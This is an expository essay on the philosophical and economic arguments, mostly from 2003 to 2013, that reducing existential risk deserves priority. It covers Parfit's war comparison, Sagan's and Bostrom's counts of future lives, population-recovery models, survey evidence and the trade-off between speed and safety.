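# Arguments that existential risk reduction deserves priority, 2003 to 2013

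## What was being claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

Existential risk reduction is the effort to make it less likely that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. According to Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, artists and scientists have speculated about natural causes of human extinction since the late nineteenth century, but the academic field is only about two decades old. They trace its beginnings to transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to remake their bodies and minds. A later wave of work grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where their money and time do the most good. Between 2003 and 2013, a handful of philosophers, economists and risk analysts worked out the case for giving priority to reducing existential risk. They built on the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984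 comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone.

The claim is that someone who wants to do as much good as possible, and who gives no extra weight to their own family, country or century, should work first on lowering existential risk. Extinction would prevent all later lives, and there could be a great many of them, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction may do more good on average than a large and certain benefit to people now alive, such as curing disease or relieving poverty. This is a claim about which outcomes are better. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) expressly sets aside the separate questions of how much the present generation must sacrifice and whose job the work is.

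### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that extinction would be very bad, worse than the number of deaths suggests. Hanson (2008) made this claim in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, on the grounds that a disaster that kills everyone also prevents all future generations. Hanson added that humanity might have been about to end anyway, and that some other mammal might evolve within a few million years and build a society we would respect. Neither is certain, so the loss remains great. Someone can accept all this and still spend nothing on prevention, because it doesn't establish whether prevention works or what it costs.

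A stronger claim is that reducing the risk is a good use of money. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if its probability is very low, and estimated the cost-effectiveness of stopping large asteroids as an example. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, had similarly argued in the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* that governments should do substantially more about asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, the law professor Parson (2007) found that conclusion persuasive for each risk but thought Posner had developed the general cost-benefit method in little depth and applied it unevenly.

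The strongest version of the claim is a ranking that puts reducing existential risk above every other way of doing good. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, came closest to it, but limited the claim to certain moral theories. He called risk reduction a "dominant priority" in many theories that judge actions by the total value of their consequences. For many other moral theories, he claimed only that it is a very important concern. Beckstead also defended a ranking, but he put the general course of the far future at the top and treated extinction as one way for it to go wrong. His ranking was for the world as a whole, since the best thing for a particular person to do may differ. He said he was not very confident in it, and wanted readers to conclude that it could well be true and deserved more thought.

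The more modest wording is still in use. Longtermism is the current name for the wider family of views. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it in *Essays on Longtermism* as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time", which need not mean the top priority. Longtermism is also distinct from the claim that preventing extinction is especially valuable, a distinction made in the guide to the subject on PhilPapers, an online philosophy index.

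### The terms

Bostrom uses *existential risk* to mean a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An *existential catastrophe* is the extinction or loss itself. A 1 percent chance that a plague kills everyone is an existential risk. A plague certain to kill nine people in ten would not be an existential risk if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

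In the definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes whatever humans may turn into, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by an admirable successor would not count as a catastrophe. Humanity can also lose its potential without dying out. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or it might reach the height of its technological powers and use them so badly that little of value results. Bostrom's example of the latter is a rich world run by machines that have no conscious experience. Whether a given future is that bad is a question about values, so existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. *Extinction of the human species*, a review published after this period, repeats the definition almost word for word.

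*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives, which is higher than that of saving 4 lives for certain. Beckstead, Singer and Wage use the same reasoning when they argue that nobody would ignore a possible nuclear meltdown because its probability was only 1 in 1,000. The probabilities in arguments about existential risk are mostly degrees of belief, since nobody can observe how often humanity goes extinct.

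On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. A world of ten people with 5 units of well-being each (50 in all) is therefore better than a world of four people with 10 units each (40 in all). On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If five people live happily on an island and could have a child who would be equally happy, without any change to their own lives, the sixth life makes things better on the total view but makes no difference on a person-affecting view, because a person who never exists misses nothing. On both views, killing the five would be terrible, but only the total view counts the happy lives their descendants would have had as a further loss.

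*Discounting* means reducing the value of future benefits when comparing them with present ones, and the *discount rate* is the percentage reduction per year. One reason to discount is that money can earn interest. At 5 percent interest, $100 today becomes $105 next year, so $105 next year is worth only $100 now. Discounting for this reason doesn't count anyone's welfare for less. *Pure time preference*, by contrast, means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. With a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, saving 100 lives seventy years from now counts for about as much as saving 50 today. Over thousands of years, the same rate makes almost any benefit count for practically nothing.

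### The texts

Bostrom published his first version of the argument in 2003, in a short paper on *astronomical waste*, the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused because advanced technology is delayed. Hanson, an economist, asked how a disaster turns into a collapse of society. Weitzman (2009), also an economist, worked on a problem Posner had noticed, that people often do not know the probability of the worst disasters, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, asked how much risk of extinction a generation may acceptably leave in place.

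| Year | Author | Who the author was | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Parfit | Philosopher at Oxford | How much worse is a war that kills everyone than one that kills 99 percent? |
| 2003 | Bostrom | Philosopher, later at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Should someone who wants the most well-being hurry technology along or make it safe? |
| 2004 | Posner | US federal appeals judge and law lecturer | Can cost-benefit analysis guide the response to disasters that might end civilization? |
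| 2007 | Matheny | Health policy researcher at Johns Hopkins | What does it cost to lower the risk of extinction, and is it worth it? |
| 2008 | Hanson | Economist at George Mason University | How do disasters lead to social collapse, and how might a few people survive one? |
| 2009 | Tonn | Researcher on obligations to future generations | What risk of human extinction is acceptable? |
| 2009 | Weitzman | Economist at Harvard | What can economics recommend when the odds of catastrophe are tiny and unknown? |
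| 2013 | Bostrom | Philosopher at Oxford | What rule should guide people who care about humanity as a whole? |
| 2013 | Beckstead | Doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers | Is shaping the far future what matters most? |

### The four steps

Different as they are, most of these texts draw on one line of reasoning. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, call it the long-run argument and follow it from Parfit through Matheny's asteroids to later studies of climate change and pandemics. It has four steps:

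1. The future may be very large, because humanity could last a very long time and have very many descendants.
2. The value of that future adds up, so that twice as many good lives are worth about twice as much.
3. Some of the things people can do now change the probability that this future happens.
4. Therefore that probability matters more than the ordinary benefits the same effort could bring.

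A small calculation shows how the steps fit together. Suppose that the future will hold a million good lives if humanity survives this century and none if it does not. A project that raises the chance of survival from 90 to 91 percent then adds 10,000 expected lives:

gain = change in probability × value of the future = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Suppose that the same money would build a hospital that saves 2,000 people for certain. The project wins by five to one. If the future would hold only 100,000 lives, the gain falls to 1,000 and the hospital wins; the two tie at 200,000. The hospital's benefit stays fixed while the project's grows with the size of the future, which is why so much of the literature is about how large that future could be. (The comparison ignores what the 2,000 patients and their descendants go on to do. Beckstead calls such consequences ripple effects, and thinks that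 nobody knows how large they are.)

Bostrom, Matheny and Beckstead rely on all four steps. So does a later paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues first that the expected number of future beings is vast and then that people can improve those beings' prospects. Others in the table rely on fewer. Hanson uses the first two steps to explain why extinction is a special harm, then turns to survival. Weitzman's argument depends on how little anyone can learn about extreme outcomes and does not require trillions of descendants. Tonn derives limits on risk from obligations to later generations, such as fairness and keeping their options open.

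Doubts about the first step concern how long humanity would survive. If it faces a 1 in 10 chance of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about ten centuries, however long the Earth stays habitable. Saving it from one danger today then gains much less than the largest estimates imply. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) lists ignoring this *background risk* among the errors that have inflated estimates of the value of prevention. A defender can answer with the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that the danger is high now but will become very low once humanity has survived the next few centuries.

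The second step contains several assumptions, which Beckstead separated by dividing history into long periods of, say, a thousand years. He assumed that a period with good lives is better than an empty one. Person-affecting views put that in doubt, at least where the people in question would not otherwise exist. He also assumed that a period's value does not depend on when it comes, which anyone with a pure time preference will deny. Finally, he assumed that what one period contributes mostly does not depend on the others. A critic might reply that further good centuries count for less once there have been enough of them. The total view satisfies all three assumptions, but other views do too, so refuting the total view is not enough to defeat the argument.

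The third step raises the practical questions of how much it costs to lower the probability of extinction by a given amount, and how anyone would know whether the money had worked. The answers depend partly on whether a disaster that killed most people would go on to kill the rest. Many terrible events carry little risk of extinction if small groups would probably survive. If they would not, a *refuge*, a place stocked and staffed so that a few people could survive and repopulate the Earth, might be worth a great deal.

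Someone who grants the first three steps can still resist the fourth, which treats an uncertain prospect as worth exactly its expected value. That leads towards *fanaticism*, which means preferring any chance, however small, of a large enough good to a certain modest good. The vast size of the future might also seem a reason to reach it sooner rather than more safely. Bostrom's answer became *maxipok*, the rule of maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But a future that avoids catastrophe can still go much better or much worse, so Beckstead preferred to speak of *trajectory changes*, lasting changes in how well the long-term future goes. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, makes this objection to maxipok, arguing that this century might bring a *lock-in*, which would fix values, institutions or shares of power so firmly that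 later generations could not change them.

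## Why would killing everyone be so much worse than killing 99 percent?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, since nearly all the deaths happen there. He himself thought the difference between killing 99 percent and killing everyone was "very much greater".

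Parfit thought killing everyone would be much worse because of how long humanity may have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. On that scale, five thousand years out of a billion is about 0.4 seconds.

### Deaths now and lives never lived

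Bostrom, who quotes the passage, later turned the billion years into a number of lives. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10^16 more lives (ten million billion). With about 8 billion people alive today, the two losses look like this:

| Step | People killed | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From peace to the 99 percent war | 7.92 billion | Few, if the survivors soon rebuild |
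| From the 99 percent war to extinction | 80 million | About 10^16 |

Killing the last 80 million people would therefore lose more than a million times as many lives as killing the first 7.92 billion. If the world stayed almost empty for ten thousand years before the survivors' descendants repopulated it, up to another 100 billion lives would be lost, but killing the last 80 million would still be about 90,000 times worse.

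On the same assumptions, ten million lives begin every year, so about 800 more years of history would outweigh the deaths of the first 99 percent. Someone who expects civilization to last only a few thousand more years, rather than a billion, can therefore still agree with Parfit about which loss is greater, but not that it is a million times greater.

Adding up lives was only one of the grounds Parfit mentioned. He attributed it to classical utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick, for whom destroying mankind would be a crime because of the happiness lost. People who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress could reach the same ranking, because the highest achievements would probably come in future centuries. The *Philosophy Now* article *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* treats moral progress as Parfit's main concern, because if everyone died, humanity would never answer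 its most fundamental moral question. That fits the end of the book, which is about progress in moral philosophy. But the comparison depends on how much history is still to come, and it holds whether one values happiness or these achievements most.

### Schell and Sagan

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) had already separated the two losses. He called extinction a "second death", the death of mankind in addition to the deaths of all the people in it. He imagined a nuclear war that killed billions but left a few million survivors, who might repopulate the Earth. Then he imagined a substance that sterilized everyone and did no other harm. Nobody would die early, but the species would end. Parfit's third outcome combines the killing with the loss of the future, whereas the sterilization case involves only the loss of the future.

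Schell wondered what standing people who would never be born could have, and against whom the crime of preventing their births would be committed. He did not try to count them. Part of his answer came from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote of a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and science that outlasts each person who adds to it. Elsewhere in *The Fate of the Earth* he treated extinction as an infinite loss and concluded that people must act as though a nuclear war were certain to end the species. This gives little help in choosing between policies, because if any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, cutting the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent gains nothing.

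The astronomer Carl Sagan put a finite number on the loss a year later. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could bring months of darkness and extreme cold. Until then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for such a war. Some argued that killing everyone would be worse by only one order of magnitude, that is, about ten times. Sagan thought this left out most of the loss, because it ignored everyone who would have been born later. A successful species lasts roughly ten million years, which is 100,000 lifetimes of a century each. With a steady population of about 5 billion, that makes:

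100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion future lives

By this measure, extinction was a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Sagan did not think numbers captured everything. He wrote that extinction would also destroy culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

Bostrom's 10^16 is twenty times Sagan's total because it assumes a hundred times as many years and a fifth as many people alive at once. Sagan based his time span on how long species tend to last, while Parfit used how long Earth will remain habitable. Sagan's smaller war was also much less destructive than Parfit's and would leave most of humanity alive, so Sagan had less need to ask whether the survivors could rebuild.

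### What the ranking assumes

Killing everyone is much worse than killing 99 percent only if future lives count, even when the people concerned will never exist. On a person-affecting view they do not count, and most of the difference disappears. Parfit returned to this question in a later paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, with a case that involves no killing. He imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends with them. He expected some pessimists to see nothing bad in this, because they think most lives contain too much suffering, but he expected the same of some optimists.

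The argument also requires that future lives be good. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit never firmly established this. In a 2011 book, Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth it, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. The philosopher David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people. If he is right, preventing all later generations would be a benefit to weigh against the deaths.

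The argument from the number of future lives also assumes that the value of those lives adds up, at least roughly. A person who cares mainly about art and science doesn't need that assumption, but still needs someone to be alive to continue the work.

The comparison depends on how well the survivors of the 99 percent war would recover. Suppose the future after peace is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If the survivors' future would be worth 90, the war destroys 10 and killing the survivors destroys another 90. If their future would be worth only 30, the war destroys 70 and killing them destroys 30. Parfit's ranking therefore holds only if the survivors could expect more than half of what peace would have brought, and the second loss is "very much greater" only if they could expect nearly all of it. Any chance that they would die out anyway lowers the expected value of their future.

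### Would the population come back?

Alexandrie and Eden accept that future lives are good, count equally and add up in value, but they object to the assumption that humanity would recover from a disaster that left some survivors. The number of people who live afterwards depends on how many children the survivors have, and economists have several models of that choice.

Take a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves farms and factories standing. Each survivor now has twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages rise, much as living standards did in Europe after the Black Death. What happens next differs between the models:

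- In the *Malthusian model*, natural resources limit the population. Richer survivors have more children until their numbers reach the old limit, and the population recovers completely.
- In the *social determinants model*, custom decides how many children people want, and wages make no difference. The population stays at half of what it would have been until customs change.
- In the *Barro-Becker model*, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, higher incomes make children easier to afford, but higher wages also make the time spent on them more costly. With standard values for the model's parameters, Alexandrie and Eden found that the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 percent. After larger losses it ends up even smaller, relative to where it would have been, than the disaster left it.

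A war also destroys factories and cities. If it kills half the people and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, and so do the economic reasons for having children. If half the workers with half the capital produce half the output, the population stays 50 percent lower permanently.

Parfit's ranking reverses if a war that destroys 99 percent of people and capital leaves the population 99 percent lower forever. Of the 10^16 lives that peace would have brought, the war prevents 9.9 × 10^15, and killing the survivors prevents only the remaining 10^14. The war therefore causes 99 times as much loss as killing the survivors, even though every future life counts in full.

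A population of 80 million growing by 1 percent a year would reach 8 billion in about 460 years. But in these models, a world at peace could have grown at the same rate and would still be a hundred times larger. The damaged world catches up only if the undamaged one reaches a population ceiling and stays there. The disagreement is therefore about whether land, energy or some other resource will limit the population during most of the future.

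Alexandrie and Eden doubt that such limits explain births today, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen and is below replacement in many countries. But they say the limits might return if natural selection favours people who want larger families, or if artificial intelligence brings rapid growth that eventually runs short of energy or land. Over a billion years, Parfit's assumption looks safer, at least if humanity keeps growing until something stops it, because a permanent 99 percent loss requires today's economic relationships, or the survivors' customs, to persist for as long as humanity does. But if people choose to keep their numbers well below what the Earth can support, there is no particular reason for the population after a catastrophe to catch up with the one that would have existed without it. Even where resources set the limit, a war that permanently ruined farmland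 would lower it.

Alexandrie and Eden were chiefly interested in where a philanthropist should spend money. They compare disasters by a *long-term value ratio*:

ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

The ratio of the percentage of future lives lost to the percentage of present people killed is 100/100, or 1, for extinction. For a war that permanently halves the population, it is 50/50, also 1, but it falls towards 0 if the population soon recovers. The ratio measures value for money on the assumption that governments already spend on each risk until one more dollar would save as many present lives there as anywhere else. Extinction would kill twice as many present people as the war, so the extra dollar must reduce the probability of the war by twice as much. If the war's effects are permanent, this larger reduction makes up for the smaller loss,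 and preventing the war is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

They also tried out an actual purchase. Saving a life with malaria bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the region another person's share of the world's capital costs about $40,000. At $45,000 a life, $100 saves 0.0022 of a life. If that raises the population permanently by the same proportion, and the future would otherwise hold 10^24 lives, the gain is:

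(0.0022 ÷ 8 billion) × 10^24 = 2.75 × 10^11 lives

This is about a thousand times the gain that *The Case for Strong Longtermism* estimated for $100 spent on preventing pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden do not take the figure literally, since the Barro-Becker model would have to hold forever. Nearly all of it comes from the 10^24 future lives, and with that many lives, any effect that a model treats as permanent will look enormous. The comparison between disasters also has a practical weakness, because spending on pandemic preparedness lowers the odds of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together. Alexandrie and Eden's objection casts doubt on the claim that nothing else could be worth as much as preventing extinction, but it does not lower the value of preventing extinction.

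### Do most people disagree with Parfit?

Parfit offered no evidence for his prediction about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 percent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

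Some groups read a different version. One read about zebras instead of humans, and another about sterilization instead of death. A third was reminded that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. A fourth read that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Two smaller samples were 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction was the greater one.

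| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him, at least when they answer without further prompting. Even fewer might well have agreed with him about his 99 percent war, because the final step would account for only 1 percent of the deaths. But many of the same people would apparently agree with him under different assumptions. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims and overlook the long term, and that they care about the quality of the future. The zebra results fit this explanation. The sterilization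 results fit it less clearly, because the increase in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

The jump in the last row may have another cause. Participants given the reminder read only that recovery was possible, while those given the description of a very good future read that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size". The latter group therefore received two of Parfit's assumptions at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better future from that of a guaranteed recovery.

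The American and Oxford samples were repeats of the British study, but no other team appears to have rerun the comparison since. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a later paper by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues on a related question, found that participants preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. Participants seem to value the survival of humanity for its own sake, which would support Parfit's ranking without the need to add up happiness.

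However, people can think extinction would be bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66 and 70 percent of participants in American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. In one American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent and said it would have to reach 30 percent for prevention to deserve first place. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not lead people to give preventing extinction a higher priority.

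## Why did Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in 2003?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted the people who could live around other stars, whereas Parfit and Sagan had counted those who could still live on Earth. He started with what is lost by getting there late, while the energy of those stars goes unused. He then showed why this loss doesn't mean that advanced technology should arrive as soon as possible, which looks like the obvious conclusion on the total view.

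### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The larger the region, he noted, the greater the chance that some other civilization would have settled parts of it first. He used three figures:

- The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations (basic computing steps) per second.
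- A human brain performs the equivalent of 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

He assumed that such a computer could run simulated minds with experiences like ours, and that simulating their surroundings would add little to the cost. The number of minds that could exist at any one time is then:

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. The least secure figure is the 10^42, which Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript about computers built around stars. But he had rejected a much larger estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, at least 10^46 lives per century, because it assumed that a civilization could put all the wasted energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

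Bostrom gave a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be conscious. It assumes 10^10 biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and more than 10^13 lives would be lost for each second of delay.

Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose over a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people now alive. On the total view, someone who brought settlement forward by one second would therefore do more good than someone who saved everyone on Earth from death. Hardly any charity could compete with scientific research or economic growth, which might bring settlement forward by far more than a second.

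### Trading delay against risk

This case for haste assumes that settlement will eventually happen. If humanity goes extinct first, it loses all the centuries of settlement instead of one. Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

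Bostrom didn't write out the arithmetic, but it is short. Suppose that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving to settle the supercluster, which will stay usable for a billion years. The expected number of usable years is:

0.90 × 1,000 million = 900 million

Now suppose that going more slowly would raise the chance of survival to 91 percent. The delay breaks even when it leaves the same number of expected years:

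0.91 × (1,000 million − delay) = 900 million

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 11 million years. If the chance starts at only 50 percent, the same increase is proportionally larger and is worth a delay of almost 20 million years.

In this calculation, the choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future could last, not on the number of lives per century. Whether a settled supercluster would support 10^38 lives per century or 10^23, the same number multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it cancels out. Bostrom's totals matter when someone compares space settlement with ordinary charity.

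A year's delay reduces the future's value by about one part in a billion, so a delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion for each year it lasts. Bostrom went further and wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement would outweigh any effect on its timing. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk would justify only about nine hours of delay, but it holds for any reduction that people could hope to detect.

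Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The exchange rate supports only the part of this conclusion that puts safety ahead of speed. Bostrom did not compare safety with other ways of improving the far future, such as improving the civilization that settles the stars.

### What a year's delay costs

One part in a billion is a round number based on the lifespan of galaxies. In his blog post *Astronomical waste*, Paul Christiano (2013) put an upper bound of one part in 10 billion on the yearly loss, using little more than the age of the universe. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, sets out the reasoning. The universe is over 10 billion years old, so there is no reason to expect, before looking at the evidence, that natural processes destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of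 its value each year. A much faster process would probably have finished long ago, and it would be a strange coincidence if one were starting just now.

According to the entry, a decade of delay reduces the value humanity could attain by about a billionth. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe during that decade reduces the expected value by a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

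The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out the loss from astronomy. Because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, distant galaxies eventually recede so fast that nothing sent from here can catch them. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, light that left today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion lost each year is three times as large as the proportional fall in the radius:

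3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds the share of reachable galaxies lost each year to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, but he had already argued in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) that only the relative loss matters and that it gives humanity no reason to rush. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years would lose 20 percent.

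| Basis of the estimate | Loss per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| A typical species lasts a million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| Bostrom: galaxies last billions of years | 1 in 1 billion or less | 10 million years or more |
| Ord: the reachable universe is shrinking | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Christiano: the age of the universe | 1 in 10 billion or less | 100 million years or more |

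(The last column counts one percentage point as 1 percent of the future's value, which slightly understates it unless survival is nearly certain.)

Ord's rate is about twice what Christiano gave as a maximum, so Christiano's figure is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figure also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the force behind the universe's accelerating expansion stays constant. If that force grew stronger, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization that waited might run out of time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies people could reach.

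Ord also gives reasons to think that delay wastes less than Bostrom's focus on unused starlight implies. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light, more than fifty times as much. If a civilization could use that energy, the starlight it had missed would hardly matter. It might even do better to wait, because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation as today. Ord doubts that anyone could build hardware that works in such cold, and notes that other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. But if the strategy worked, most simulated lives would take place in the very distant future, and a civilization that started late would lose almost none of them.

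### If later years are worth more

The exchange rate treats each usable year as equally valuable. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, allows the value of a year to change as civilization develops. Suppose that humanity reaches every stage of its development one year earlier but still ends on the same date. It skips a year at today's level and gains one at the final level:

gain = value of the final year − value of the present year

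A higher chance of survival adds to the expected value of every future year, so it is worth more the longer the future lasts, while the gain from arriving early stays the same. If a species lasts a million years and spends most of them at a high and steady level, reaching that level a year early is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

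The case for speed is stronger if value keeps growing. While settlers are spreading outwards in every direction, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. If value grew in the same way until the end, the final year would be worth four times the average one. A year's delay in a billion-year future would then lose four parts in a billion of the total value, which is still far too little to put speed ahead of safety.

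Exponential growth would change the ranking of safety and speed. If value grew by 2 percent a year until the end, a year's delay would make every later year about 2 percent worse, which is as bad as a 2 percent fall in the chance of survival. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long, though an economist who extrapolates from the past two centuries might find such growth natural. After ten thousand years, value would have multiplied by about 10^86, while the reachable universe contains at most about 10^23 stars, so the value each star supports would have to grow without limit.

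### Settlement, good lives and the limits of value

Nobody knows whether people can settle other galaxies. A spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years, slow down on arrival and establish a new outpost of civilization, and Ord thinks the journey would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can, but the proportion of reachable matter lost per year of delay is nearly the same at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. If nobody ever leaves the Earth, the number of lives at stake falls from 10^23 at a time to a few billion, but Parfit's billion years are still long enough to make a reduction in risk of one percentage point worth some 10 million years of delay.

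The blogger Peter (2007) noted in *Astronomical Waste* that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if other intelligent life very probably already occupied most of the universe, because humanity's extinction would then leave few resources unused. But Peter knew of no plausible argument that the probability was that high.

Bostrom also assumed that future lives would be worth living. He thought this a modest assumption, since most people consider present lives worthwhile, and any civilization capable of settling the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilization that could provide good conditions for everyone might not do so. A ruler might use its wealth to keep vast numbers of beings in misery. If future lives were bad enough on average to make their total value negative, hastening settlement would do harm, and making it more certain would do even more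 harm. This assumption therefore matters more than the feasibility of space travel, which affects how much is at stake but not whether survival is good.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require value to double whenever resources do. He allowed that part of what matters, such as diversity, might grow more slowly than the population, as long as a significant part kept adding up across lives. That part could include friendship, beauty and noble character as well as happiness.

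*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a rival view on which value has a ceiling. It imagines a future society of a hundred billion people at a time who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with almost no suffering among animals. Common sense suggests that this society would already have a large share of the value of the best possible future. If so, settling billions of galaxies would add comparatively little value, and settling them late would lose even less. Extinction before such a society existed would still lose nearly all the possible value. A ceiling on value therefore strengthens the case for safety over speed, although it removes the astronomical totals that made both seem more important than curing disease.

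*Beyond Existential Risk* also raises a difficulty for people who think there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, a future devoted to suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future would then make survival bad in expectation. Anyone who uses a limit on goodness to defend Bostrom's ranking has to explain why badness should be limited too.

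### Can faster technology be safer?

Putting safety first may still favor developing technology faster, if the technology makes humanity safer. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year until it develops a protective technology. Getting that technology a year earlier removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which by Bostrom's exchange rate is worth a million years of delay.

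Other dangers come with an invention. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a weapon like a nuclear bomb, but more destructive and easier to obtain, whose discovery soon leads to extinction. If all progress happens a year earlier, so do the discovery and the extinction. Humanity reaches each later stage a year sooner but gets no extra time there, so it loses a year at the present level. In such a world, faster progress is harmful even if haste doesn't make people careless.

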